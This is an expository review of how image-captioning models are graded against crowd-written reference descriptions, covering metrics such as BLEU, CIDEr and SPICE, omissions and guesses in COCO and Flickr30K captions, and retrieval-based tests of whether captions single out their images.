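# Human-written descriptions as ground truth: what happens when the reference is inaccurate or too coarse to grade a model

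## How human-written descriptions are collected and used to grade models

Automatic description is the task of producing a short text about an item such as a photograph, a video or a 3D object. Most of the research has dealt with still photographs, as Bernardi, Cakici and colleagues noted in their survey *Automatic Description Generation from Images* (2016), and describing photographs is usually called image captioning. Researchers could compare models by having people rate every output, but that is expensive and must be repeated for each new model. Instead, they usually pay people to describe each item once, then have a program compute how closely each model's output resembles those descriptions.

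A reference, or gold annotation, is a human-written sentence treated as the correct answer when grading a model. A reference-based metric scores the model's output by how closely it resembles the reference. Most references come from crowd workers, who are paid per item through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Because the metric treats the reference as correct, a mistake or gap in the reference can become a mistake in the model's score.

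### One photograph, five references and a score

Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, print a photograph of two women at a table along with the five sentences that crowd workers wrote about it:

| Worker | Reference | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | two women are sitting at a white table | 8 |
| 2 | two women sit at a table in a small store | 10 |
| 3 | two women sit across each other at a table smile for the photograph | 13 |
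| 4 | two women sitting in a small store like business | 9 |
| 5 | two woman are sitting at a table | 7 |

Suppose a captioning model outputs "two women are sitting at a small table". One common way to score it is BLEU, a metric that Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, devised for machine translation. BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, for n from one to four. All eight single words of the model's sentence occur somewhere in the references. Of its seven word pairs, six occur and "small table" does not. Four of the six three-word runs have a match, and so do three of the five four-word runs. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these fractions:

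(8/8 × 6/7 × 4/6 × 3/5)^(1/4) ≈ 0.77

It then multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, which lowers the score of outputs that are too short. The penalty is e^(1 − r/c) when c is at most r, and 1 otherwise, where c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference closest to it in length. Worker 1 also wrote eight words, so the penalty is 1 and the score stays at 0.77.

The word "small" gets credit because two workers called the store small, though none of them wrote that the table was small. The plainer sentence "two women are sitting at a table" would score a perfect 1, since every run of up to four words in it appears in at least one reference. The program doesn't use the photograph to score either sentence. Anderson and colleagues say the same of their own metric, for which they treat caption evaluation as a purely linguistic problem and disregard the image.

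To keep repetition from inflating the score, BLEU also limits how many times a word can count to the number of times it appears in the reference that uses it most. The output "the the the the the the the" therefore scores 2/7 on single words against "The cat is on the mat", instead of 7/7. Papineni and colleagues also pooled the counts over a whole test set and warned that scores for individual sentences will often differ from human judgment.

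### Where the references come from

The photograph of the two women belongs to Microsoft COCO, a collection of everyday scenes from the photo-sharing site Flickr. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes how workers on Mechanical Turk wrote the captions. Each worker saw an image, a text box and seven rules. The caption had to describe all the important parts of the scene and contain at least eight words. Workers were told not to begin with "There is", use proper names, report what a person might say, or describe what might have happened before or after the picture. Another rule was "Do not describe unimportant details", and each worker had to decide which details those were. Every image received five captions from people working independently, and 5,000 randomly chosen test images received forty, for a total of just over a million captions.

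The five-caption format is older than COCO. Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier (2013) used it for 8,000 Flickr photographs in *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task*, and explained why they paid people to write new captions instead of using those already on the web. People who caption their own photographs tend to add what the viewer cannot see. In a sample of 100 captions from a large Flickr collection, 67 gave information that nobody could get from the image, such as names of people and places, and another 23 covered only a small detail or were mere commentary. An existing set of longer descriptions, averaging 23.1 words, gave too much attention to minor visible details. One described at length two flight attendants who are barely visible beside an airplane. Short sentences by people who knew nothing about the occasion seemed the best way to record what the picture itself shows.

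Their instructions differed from COCO's by discouraging captions that were too general. Hodosh and colleagues showed workers a picture of a dog in a red sombrero with sample captions and ratings. "The dog is angry because he is hungry" was rated bad because it was speculation, and "The dog" was rated very bad because it could describe any image of any dog. COCO's seven rules ban several kinds of speculation, but none requires a sentence that distinguishes the image from others.

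COCO became the standard partly because of its size and partly because of its evaluation server. Research groups had been using different metrics, and different programs to compute the same metric, so their scores were hard to compare. Chen and colleagues kept the test captions private and let anyone submit model outputs to the server, which scored them all with one fixed set of programs. The survey *From Show to Tell* (2021) lists COCO as the most commonly used captioning dataset.

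### The other main metrics

METEOR (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005), also built for translation, does not require words to match exactly. The version on the COCO server pairs the words of the two sentences one to one, first by exact form and then by synonym, stem and paraphrase. It then takes a weighted harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that were matched and the share of the reference's words that were matched, giving more weight to the second. A penalty lowers the score if the matched words are scattered in many separate chunks. When there are several references, METEOR keeps the highest score. ROUGE, a metric from text summarization, also rewards matching the reference's words, and its usual captioning form looks for the longest sequence of words that both sentences share in the same order.

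Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2015) designed *CIDEr* to measure consensus, or how close a caption comes to what most people would write about the image. They reasoned that a word found in captions all over the dataset carries little information about any one picture. CIDEr therefore weights each n-gram by its frequency within the sentence, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of images in the dataset over the number of images whose references contain it. These weights form a vector for each sentence, and CIDEr compares two sentences by the cosine of their vectors, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 for identical sentences and 0 for sentences with no weighted n-gram in common.

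A made-up dataset of 1,000 images shows the effect. Say that "a" and "on" occur in the references of every image, "sits" and "stands" in 200 each, "bird" in 50, "branch" in 20 and "eagle" in 5. The weights, leaving out the frequency term because all the sentences below have five words, are then:

| Word | Images with the word | Weight, ln(1000/images) |
|---|---|---|
| a, on | 1,000 | 0 |
| sits, stands | 200 | 1.61 |
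| bird | 50 | 3.00 |
| branch | 20 | 3.91 |
| eagle | 5 | 5.30 |

For the reference "eagle sits on a branch", the model output "eagle stands on a branch" gets a cosine similarity of 0.94, while "bird sits on a branch" gets 0.51. Both outputs match four of the reference's five words, so BLEU computed on single words would score them equally. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if the worker had written "bird" and the model "eagle", the model would again score 0.51, this time for being more specific than the reference.

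The full metric averages over all references and over n-grams of one to four words. The COCO server uses a variant, CIDEr-D, which penalizes differences in length, limits credit for repetition and multiplies the score by ten, so scores can exceed 1.

Vedantam and colleagues tested CIDEr against human judgments of how similar sentences are. Workers read one reference and two candidate sentences, without seeing the picture, and picked the candidate more similar to the reference. On pairs from a set of photographs, CIDEr with 48 references per image agreed with the workers 84 percent of the time, while single-word BLEU with the usual five references agreed 76 percent of the time. Vedantam and colleagues also note that the sentence most like a typical human description is often not the one people judge best.

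SPICE compares small statements of fact instead of runs of words. A parser breaks each caption into objects, attributes and relations, and SPICE pools those from all the references. A simplified parse by hand of the model's sentence about the two women gives five facts: women, two women, table, small table, sitting at the table. The references might give eight: women, two women, table, white table, store, small store, sitting at the table, sitting in the store. Four of the model's five facts match, covering four of the references' eight, so the score is the harmonic mean of 4/5 and 4/8, or 0.62. The model gets no credit for "small" here, because the references apply it to the store. Anderson and colleagues tested metrics on the entries to the 2015 COCO captioning contest, correlating each metric's scores with the share of each system's captions that people found at least as good as a human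 one. The correlation was 0.88 for SPICE, 0.43 for CIDEr and 0.05 for the usual four-word BLEU.

The last family uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words or sentences. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The simplest version computes one embedding per sentence and takes the cosine between the two. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) works word by word. For every word of the reference, it finds the most similar word in the model's sentence and averages those cosines. It does the same starting from the model's words, and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Rare words can again count for more. Zhang and colleagues give an example where comparing embeddings helps. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR both rank "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", because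 it shares more words with the reference. Even unrelated sentences get fairly high raw cosines, so Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring the average score b of randomly paired sentences and rescaling each score s to (s − b)/(1 − b).

### What the procedure assumes

A high score on any of these metrics is good evidence of a good description only if the references describe the item accurately, cover what matters in it, and fit it better than they fit other items. Papineni and colleagues listed two ingredients for their method, a formula and good-quality human translations, but later work has put far more effort into the formula.

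*Accuracy* is the share of a description's claims that are true, and *coverage* is the share of the salient facts that it mentions. Many papers call them precision and recall. In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) rated both by hand, on a scale from 1 to 5, for captions of 500 COCO images. One image shows a broken hydrant. Suppose it has six salient facts: there is a fire hydrant, it is red, it is broken, it is spewing water, the water runs over a street, and there is a rainbow. A model's caption was "A red fire hydrant spewing water on a street." It makes four claims, all true, so its accuracy is 4/4 and its coverage is 4/6. Kasai and colleagues gave it 5 for accuracy and 3 for coverage. A crowd worker's caption, which also mentioned the damage and the rainbow, got 5 for both.

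If the model had written "beach" for "street", its accuracy would fall to 3/4. Its coverage would not change, because Kasai and colleagues correct wrong details before they rate coverage, so that one error does not lower both scores. This rule keeps vague captions from outscoring informative ones that contain a mistake. For a photograph of an otter with two frisbees, "there is something on something" would get 5 for accuracy and 1 for coverage, an average of 3. A caption that called the otter a dog but described the beach and the colors of both frisbees correctly would get 3 and 5, an average of 4.

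References can also be judged on accuracy and coverage. If a reference is inaccurate, a model that repeats the error gets credit and a model that avoids it doesn't. If a reference omits a correct detail, such as the rainbow, a model gets no credit for mentioning it, and most metrics will lower its score for the extra words.

Discrimination needs a separate test because it depends on the other items in the collection. One reference in the CIDEr paper, "A cow is standing in a field," is true and arguably covers the main facts, but it would fit a great many photographs of cows. Another worker mentioned the hair over the animal's eyes, which narrows the choice a good deal. A description can also discriminate well despite poor coverage. For example, "a rainbow over a fire hydrant" leaves out most of the six facts but would still identify its photograph in nearly any set.

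### Variation is not a flaw

References also differ when nobody has made a mistake. Two COCO workers described one image as "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it". The sentences mean almost the same thing but have no words in common. A model that produced either one would score poorly on word overlap against the other, even though both are accurate.

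Human-written captions also score much higher when they have more references to match. Chen and colleagues collected one extra caption for each test image and scored it as if a model had written it. These captions got a four-word BLEU of 0.217 against five references and 0.471 on the images with forty references, although the captions were no better.

More references also help with omissions, up to a point. Chen and colleagues describe word choice with a single number p, the probability that a worker uses a word when the thing it names is in the image. p is high for "elephant" and low for an adjective such as "bright". If p is 0.2 and workers choose independently, all five references will lack the word in 0.8^5, or 33 percent, of the images where it would be true. With forty references that almost never happens. The probability model also assumes that references are true, by setting to zero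 the chance that a worker names something that is not in the image. Extra references don't help when this assumption fails, because a false word in one of forty captions is one more word for a captioning model to match.

### Current practice

Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, reviewed 314 papers from 15 venues and found 71 automatic metrics. Five of them, BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE, have been far more common than the rest since 2015, although other metrics have become more common in recent years. Every paper from 2010 to 2014 included some human evaluation, but the practice has since declined, and only 94 of the 314 papers include any. Of those 94, 19 report statistical significance and 6 report how much the raters agreed.

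Berger and colleagues also measured how well metric scores correlate with human ratings of captions. The table shows these correlations, multiplied by 100, for the five common metrics and for MPNetScore, which compares sentence embeddings. The first column uses expert ratings of human-written captions, many of them written for a different photograph. The second uses the ratings by Kasai and colleagues. The two columns use different correlation coefficients, so values can only be compared within a column.

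| Metric | Flickr8k expert ratings | Kasai and colleagues' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (four-word) | 30.8 | 10.4 |
| ROUGE | 32.3 | 18.7 |
| METEOR | 41.8 | 18.5 |
| CIDEr | 43.9 | 22.4 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 21.0 |
| MPNetScore | 54.7 | 40.4 |

MPNetScore relies on human references like the other five metrics, yet its correlation on the second set of ratings is nearly twice that of CIDEr. Much of the common metrics' weakness therefore probably comes from how they compare texts, and better text comparison can remove that part. It cannot make up for facts missing from the references. Berger and colleagues show a caption that correctly mentions a blanket which no reference includes. Polos, a metric trained to predict human ratings and among the best in their tests, still gives that caption a low score.

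## What annotators leave out, guess and get wrong

Crowd workers decide in less than half a minute which details of a photograph, such as a blanket, the reference descriptions will mention. *Collecting Image Annotations Using Amazon's Mechanical Turk* (Rashtchian, Young and colleagues, 2010) describes one such job. Each worker saw ten photographs, one at a time, and received $0.10 for writing ten sentences. The average worker finished in four minutes, or 24 seconds per photograph, and earned about $1.30 an hour. The instructions were to write concise, simple, complete sentences about the main characters, the setting or how the objects relate to each other, to use adjectives if possible and to watch spelling.

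Rashtchian and colleagues found more than half of the descriptions acceptable. Of the 5,000 sentences, 2.5 percent were empty. Many others had poor English, left out the most prominent things in the picture, or contained jokes and speculation. One photograph shows a woman with one bird on her head and another on her shoulder. The sentence "lady with birds" leaves out where the birds are, and "The lady loves the parrot" adds a feeling the worker could only guess at.

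### What seems worth saying

Spain and Perona observe in *Some Objects Are More Equal Than Others* that everyday photographs contain dozens of objects. A ten-word sentence has room for only a few of them. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) distinguish "what's in the image" from "what's worth saying". They use the term "human reporting bias" for the way people use their own judgment to choose what to mention and what to ignore.

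Some of these judgments are predictable. In *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images*, Berg and colleagues (2012) treated whatever people mention as important and looked for factors that influence what they mention. They considered composition (such as an object's size and location), the category of the object or scene, and how likely an object is to have a given attribute or appear in a given scene. Spain and Perona could roughly estimate an object's importance from simple measurements of image regions, without using the image's meaning.

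According to Chen and colleagues, COCO workers use a fitting adjective such as "bright" less reliably than a noun such as "elephant" because people are less likely to describe attributes and may pick a synonym. A worker who picks a synonym has still described the attribute, so the low rates for adjectives overstate how much goes unsaid.

### Writing for nobody in particular

What is worth saying also depends on the listener. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that conversation relies on tacit cooperation. Speakers try to give as much information as the listener needs and no more (the maxim of quantity), say only what they have evidence for (quality), stay on topic (relevance) and be clear (manner).

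Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, use these maxims to predict what captions will lack. Someone describing two pets will probably write "a cat and a dog" instead of "a cat left of a dog", because the position seems unimportant and "left" could mean the viewer's left or the dog's. Writing "six cats" requires counting and seldom helps the reader more than "a group of cats". People also don't mention that a thrown ball will come down, which is obvious, or that a picture has no parrots in it. Human readers can usually fill such gaps from context and their own knowledge, so reporting bias rarely hinders communication between people (*Towards reporting bias in visual-language datasets*, 2023), but a program that counts matching words cannot fill them.

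Workers also leave out what they take to be normal, and what they take to be normal differs between groups. Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, examined a collection of some 30,000 photographs. Among the photographs with "baby" in a caption, at least one caption mentioned ethnicity or skin color for 4 of the 36 black babies, 3 of the 66 Asian babies and 5 of the 504 white babies. The counts are small, but the gap between black and white babies (11 percent against 1 percent) is unlikely to be chance. In *Pragmatic descriptions of perceptual stimuli* (2017), van Miltenburg cites a photograph of a woman taking a picture. English captions call her Asian and Chinese captions call her middle-aged, presumably because being Asian is unremarkable in China.

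The workers who described the Flickr30K and COCO images were not told why the descriptions were needed or how they would be used, so they had to imagine a reader. In *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions*, van Miltenburg (2020) cites a personal communication that some German crowd workers, who described Flickr30K photographs for a similar project, discussed the purpose of the task on online forums.

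### Guesses

One Flickr30K photograph shows a blond young woman and a bald man with crossed arms, looking at each other indoors. One of its five captions describes roughly that. The other four are:

- "A worker is being scolded by her boss in a stern lecture."
- "A manager talks to an employee about job performance."
- "A hot, blond girl getting criticized by her boss."
- "Sonic employees talking about work."

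Van Miltenburg calls such additions unwarranted inferences, meaning statements that go beyond what the picture can tell anyone. They may happen to be true, but the worker had no way to know. After looking through part of the dataset, van Miltenburg sorted them into six kinds:

| What the worker guesses | Example |
|---|---|
| Activity | the talk about job performance |
| Ethnicity | calling dark-skinned people African-American wherever they are |
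| Event | writing that people seated in a gym are watching a game |
| Goal | a man fastens his climbing harness "in order to have some fun" |
| Relation | calling older people with children around them parents |
| Status or occupation | calling a man in a workshop a graphics designer |

The American workers did this although their instructions told them to describe only what they could see. Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, found unwarranted inferences throughout Dutch and German descriptions too. The most common was calling a woman with an infant the mother. For one photograph, workers writing in English, Dutch and German all suggested that the woman was the grandmother.

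Negations also depend on what the worker expects. "A man without a shirt playing tennis" makes sense because people usually wear shirts, and "A woman at graduation without a cap on" requires knowing what American graduates wear. In *Pragmatic factors in image description*, Van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016) searched for words such as "no", "not" and "without" and found them in 0.56 percent of Flickr30K captions and 0.54 percent of COCO captions. In more than half of the Flickr30K cases, the negation marks something as absent, and about a third of all the cases are about people without shirts. In both datasets, when one of an image's five captions has a negation, the other four have none about 86 percent of the time.

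In the 2020 paper, Van Miltenburg uses these observations to argue that the captions are not a reliable basis for evaluation, because workers speculate despite the guidelines. Van Miltenburg adds that descriptions of the same image vary so much that it is unclear what a good one should look like, and attributes both problems partly to the task's lack of a defined purpose. However, the paper is only two pages long and relies on the earlier studies. Those studies collected guesses by browsing, so they show that the guesses exist and follow patterns, but not how common they are.

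### How many captions are wrong

In *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models*, Tanti (2019) had five people rate captions for 200 COCO images. Each image came with four captions by different models and one by a crowd worker, in random order, and Tanti told the raters that a computer had written all of them. For each caption, raters could tick one box if they were satisfied with the information and another if they were satisfied with the wording. They ticked the information box in 87.1 percent of ratings for the human captions and 27 to 34 percent for the models' captions. They ticked the wording box more often for the models' captions, in 73 to 81 percent of ratings, than for the human captions, in 65.7 percent.

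All five raters agreed on the accuracy of 63 percent of the human captions, and they accepted 98.4 percent of those. Everyone therefore accepted about 124 captions and rejected 2, while the other 74 split the raters. The share of bad captions is 1 percent if all five raters must reject a caption for it to count as bad, but 38 percent if one rejection is enough, so 12.9 percent should not be read as the share that were false. Raters were also deciding whether they would accept the sentence as a description of the photograph, so they may have rejected some captions that were true but gave too little detail.

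All the raters found six of the human captions badly written, including "people on the street near a sea with waters" and "a few people are getting of a plane". The models' captions read as fluent mostly because the models had learned a few common patterns, such as "a group of people sitting on a bench", and used them consistently.

Claims about position and number in COCO captions look quite reliable. Kamath and colleagues searched the dataset for position phrases, such as "left of" and "under", and for the numbers from two to ten, then checked 100 hits of each kind to see whether the caption described a position or count visible in the image. After the check, their estimate of the share of captions that describe position stayed at 3.7 percent, and their estimate for numbers fell from 10.8 to 10.4 percent. This means nearly all the position phrases and about 96 percent of the numbers passed.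 Some of the failures may be figures of speech, so the rate of factual error is probably lower. The check does not cover guessed jobs and relationships, where errors are probably more common.

Rashtchian and colleagues checked the English in their captions. Three native speakers from the team judged 600 sentences from the first collection, and a majority of them accepted about 75 percent. Having other workers vote on the first collection worked poorly. The team then doubled the pay per sentence and collected 5,000 new sentences from workers who lived in the United States and had passed a forty-question test, mainly of spelling and grammar. A majority accepted 97 percent of a 600-sentence sample from the new collection, and the number of sentences with misspellings fell from 78 to 25. These figures measure only spelling and grammar, so a well-written but false caption would pass.

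### Descriptions that somebody needs

If the missing purpose causes some of these flaws, people who describe an image for a reason should write differently. *The Task Matters* (Ilinykh, Zarrieß and Schlangen, 2018) compares descriptions written with and without a purpose. The purposeful ones come from a game called MeetUp, in which two players start in different rooms of a virtual building and each sees only a photograph of their current room. They move around and exchange text messages until they believe they are in the same place. The researchers took 268 descriptions of 33 photographs from 25 games, then paid workers to write four captions for each photograph under COCO's instructions.

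One photograph shows a kitchen with a large poster that has the word "Contratto" on it. None of the four captions mentions the poster. One caption writer called the kitchen "very beautiful" and so clean that one could eat off the floor, and another wrote that it looked like part of an expensive place. The players in the game mentioned the poster, a white marble table, four chairs and three lights. Those details would help someone find this kitchen among others, which is what retrieval tests measure.

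| | Captions under COCO's instructions | Descriptions in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 132 | 268 |
| Average length in words | 12.5 | 8.6 |
| Phrases naming the scene or an object, per description | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Most frequent adjectives | clean, small, large, empty, beautiful | white, blue, red, left, small |

"Beautiful" and "nice" occur 15 times in the captions and never in the game. Ilinykh and colleagues conclude that the game leads to more factual descriptions, but they compared the kinds of words people used and did not check the statements against the photographs. The difference in length comes partly from the task rules, because COCO requires at least eight words and players could spread a description over several messages. But the minimum length does not explain why the caption writers named half as many things per description while using more words.

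In another experiment, which van Miltenburg summarizes, Baltaretu and Castro Ferreira changed only the instructions. They asked people to describe something in a picture so that another person could identify it. Those told to be creative, or to be clear and thorough, wrote longer descriptions. One person given no particular emphasis wrote "A monkey on a person's head", while another who was asked to be clear and thorough wrote "Small monkey with a very long tail".

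### Carelessness, instructions or normal communication

Careless or unqualified workers probably caused the typos and useless fragments such as "peace", which Rashtchian and colleagues saw only before they introduced the test. They changed the test, the residence rule and the pay together, so it is unclear which helped most. But carelessness is a poor explanation for the guesses. The Flickr30K workers also lived in the United States and had passed a spelling and grammar test, and they still wrote about bosses and job performance. Careless mistakes should also differ from one worker to the next, but three of five workers put a boss or manager into the same picture, and people writing in three languages described the same person as a grandmother. Collecting more references therefore makes one worker's odd mistake count for less in grading, but it repeats a guess that most workers share.

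The best evidence on how instructions affect captions comes from a controlled study by Kamath and colleagues. They paid people $15 an hour to caption the same 100 COCO images under one of four sets of instructions. One set was COCO's, and two came from newer datasets, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, which asked for the number and position of objects. Kamath and colleagues wrote the fourth set, which also asked for negations and for relations in time. In a further test, they used COCO's instructions on 50 of the images but required at least 50 words per caption. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained each kind of statement.

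| Instructions | Position | Number | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| COCO, at least 50 words | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Kamath and colleagues' own | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

People can write these things when asked, so inability doesn't explain the omissions. Better pay did not by itself get people to include them, and longer descriptions only added more of what people already tended to mention. COCO's ban on describing the past or future can't be the main reason for the lack of "before" and "after". The people who wrote the captions in LAION, a huge collection of image captions from the web, had no such rule, yet Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.2 percent of those captions express a relation in time.

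Instructions seem to work well when they request specific content and less well when they forbid something, since workers often ignored the rule against speculation. The study also doesn't show whether the added statements improved the captions. Including a negation in half of all captions helps only if readers can use it, and COCO never specified who the captions were for.

The remaining explanation is normal communication, which fits the pattern of the omissions and the change in wording when players had a goal. My one reservation is that it could also fit many other results.

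Kamath and colleagues expect people without a purpose to say little, because nothing requires them to say more. Van Miltenburg expects them to say as much as they can, including guesses, because they cannot tell what the reader needs. The same caption can say too much and too little, as when the workers who wrote about the boss all ignored the two soap dispensers in the picture. But an explanation that covers both problems needs a test that it could fail. In 2017, Van Miltenburg proposed collecting new captions for some of the Flickr30K photographs after telling workers how the captions would be used. If the missing purpose causes the guessing, the new captions should be more concise and more alike. The MeetUp results give some support to this prediction, but the MeetUp photographs show rooms, which give players few chances to guess at relationships between people.

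## Descriptions that are true but do not single out the item

Players in the MeetUp game had to describe a room well enough for a partner to tell it apart from other rooms. Researchers can test any description the same way. They give a reader the description and N candidate images, including the one the writer described, and record how often the reader picks that image. The reader can be a person or a retrieval model, a program that scores and ranks images by how well they fit a text.

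### Recall at k

The usual measure is recall at k, or R@k. Parekh, Baldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Crisscrossed Captions*, compute it as the fraction of times that a correct item appears among the top k results:

R@k = (1/|Q|) × Σ 1[rank(q) ≤ k]

Q is the set of test descriptions, and rank(q) is the position of the correct image in the reader's list for description q. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Sorting the candidates at random gives k/N on average.

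Suppose all ten candidates show people playing tennis. Four show a man swinging a racket, and the target is the only one of those four that also shows a crowd. The description "a man swinging a racket" is true of the target but fits the other three equally well. If a description fits m candidates equally well, even a perfect reader has to guess among them, and with k guesses scores k/m on average, or 1 if k is larger than m.

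| Description | Photographs it fits | R@1 | R@2 | R@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People playing tennis | 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A man swinging a tennis racket | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| A man swinging a tennis racket in front of a crowd | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three descriptions are true, so rating accuracy alone would not separate them. If the other nine photographs showed kitchens, all three would also score 1 for discrimination. The result also depends on the reader, and the experiments below use different candidates and readers.

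### Similar photographs and human readers

Luo, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions*, tested captions on 1,000 pairs of similar COCO photographs. For each pair, five Mechanical Turk workers read a caption written for one of the photographs and chose the photograph it matched better. Luo and colleagues consider the most reliable measure to be the share of pairs on which at least four of the five workers chose correctly. Guessing would reach that threshold on 19 percent of pairs. The last column below gives a retrieval model's accuracy on the same task. All figures are percentages.

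| Source of the caption | At least 3 of 5 correct | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 | Retrieval model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 91 | 82 | 57 | 74 |
| Model trained to raise CIDEr | 70 | 56 | 36 | 68 |
| The same, with strong training for discrimination | 78 | 65 | 45 | 80 |

The 82 percent is a share of pairs, not of individual choices. The three columns together imply that individual workers given human captions chose correctly 83 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

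The crowd workers' captions distinguished the two photographs, although each worker wrote without seeing the other photograph and was not asked to tell images apart. One wrote "a large jetliner taking off from an airport runway", and another wrote "a jet airplane flying above the clouds in the distance". The model trained on CIDEr gave both photographs the caption "a large airplane is flying in the sky".

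The choice of pairs probably exaggerates the gap. The test set starts from each photograph's nearest visual neighbor and keeps the pairs for which a captioning model produced the most similar sentences. This makes the pairs especially hard for captioning models, since they were not also selected for similar human captions. Still, the result is good evidence that COCO captions usually let a person tell two similar photographs apart.

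The retrieval model gave a different order, doing better with captions from the model trained for discrimination (80 percent) than with human captions (74 percent). Luo and colleagues had used that retrieval model's scores in the training reward, but a separately trained copy of the same design gave almost the same result, 79 percent against 74. The higher score was therefore not just due to the quirks of one copy, although the captions may still have suited the design.

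### Nearly identical video frames

In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) made the candidates much harder to separate. They used the video part of the ImageCoDe dataset, in which each set contains ten frames from one scene. The caption writers could see all ten frames and had to describe what set one of them apart. They often picked out marginal details, such as a barely visible blue backpack.

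The test used CLIP, a retrieval model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, to pick the frame that each caption described. Across 1,872 sets of frames, CLIP picked the right one 17.4 percent of the time with the human captions, against 10 percent by chance. With captions from a model called ClipCap, it reached 27.9 percent, although ClipCap was given only the target frame.

Dessì and colleagues then gave both kinds of caption to people. They used all 522 sets that CLIP had solved with model captions and 522 that it had not, so CLIP's accuracy with those captions was fixed at 50 percent. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on these 1,044 sets.

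| Reader | Human captions | Model captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3 | 12.8 |
| CLIP | 16.3 | 50.0 (by design) |

The human captions contained information that people could use and CLIP mostly couldn't, so CLIP's score of 17.4 percent understates how informative they were. Even so, people missed nearly half of the targets. Three of the researchers tried the task themselves and scored 52, 56 and 76 percent, which suggests that careless workers were not the main problem.

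CLIP's success with the model captions is harder to explain, because many of them were vague or wrong. Dessì and colleagues tested whether CLIP was only ruling out frames from distant moments in the scene. When the only candidates were the target and its two closest frames, CLIP still chose correctly 48.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent by chance.

One possible reason is that ClipCap also uses CLIP to process images, so small differences between frames might affect the caption and the retrieval score in related ways. Dessì and colleagues list the shared component as a limitation. Some later figures in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023) fit this explanation. CLIP scored 22.3 percent on ImageCoDe with human captions, 28.7 percent with ClipCap's and 24.0 percent with those of BLIP, a captioning model that is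 not built on CLIP. BLIP's advantage over human captions was much smaller than ClipCap's, but the two models differ in other ways too.

### Web images with alt-text

The main experiment in the 2023 paper used Conceptual Captions, a dataset of about three million web images. Its reference descriptions are alt-text, the text attached to an image on a web page. The dataset's makers replaced the names of people and places in this text with general terms, such as "tourist attraction".

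Dessì and colleagues started with a version of ClipCap that had learned to imitate this alt-text. They then trained it for discrimination, without using any more human captions. The model wrote a caption c for an image i, and CLIP scored the caption against that image and 99 random others. The reward was

R = log( e^s(c,i) / Σ e^s(c,j) )

where s is CLIP's matching score and the sum runs over all 100 images. The fraction can be read as the probability that CLIP assigns to the right image. A caption that fits every image equally well gives a probability of 1/100 and a reward of −4.6, while a caption that fits only the target gives a reward near 0.

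To test the captions on people, the researchers grouped each of 500 target images with nine of its nearest visual neighbors, excluding near duplicates. The second column below gives CLIP's accuracy among 100 randomly chosen candidates, and the last column gives each model's CIDEr score against the alt-text, multiplied by 100.

| Text | People, 10 similar candidates (%) | CLIP, 100 random candidates (%) | CIDEr |
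|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-text | 42.8 | 81.6 | – |
| ClipCap, imitating alt-text | 36.2 | 82.5 | 87.2 |
| ClipCap, trained for discrimination | 47.6 | 94.4 | 55.3 |

People did better with captions from the model trained for discrimination than with the human-written references. The difference is 24 sets out of 500, about one and a half standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples, so it is only moderate evidence. The improvement over the original ClipCap is much clearer, but it came with a 37 percent drop in CIDEr, which measures similarity to the references. Anyone choosing between the two models by CIDEr would have picked the one that was less useful to people.

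The examples show why the alt-text was easy to beat. One reference reads "digital art selected for the #". The original ClipCap reproduced it exactly, while the retrained model wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". Another reference mentions an outdoor amphitheater not visible in the picture. Such text may have worked well on its original page, where readers had the surrounding article.

A caption that singles out the item can also be inaccurate. The retrained model wrongly called one cartoon avatar a bird, but it also mentioned the avatar's pink nose, and that was enough for a person to find it. This caption would pass a discrimination test.

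### Why the winners differ

In the two experiments that gave people crowd-written captions, people did better with those than with any model captions. They did better with model captions only when the human text was alt-text, whose writers were not describing a picture for someone who had to find it. The 2023 result is therefore weak evidence about COCO or Flickr30K references.

Results from retrieval models are less consistent. When CLIP had to pick the target from 100 random COCO images, it succeeded 76.3 percent of the time with human captions and 84.8 percent with captions from a ClipCap model trained on COCO and then for discrimination. CLIP's scores favor these captioning models because it supplied their training reward, but on Flickr30K human captions still did slightly better, at 88.7 percent against 87.8 for the best model captions.

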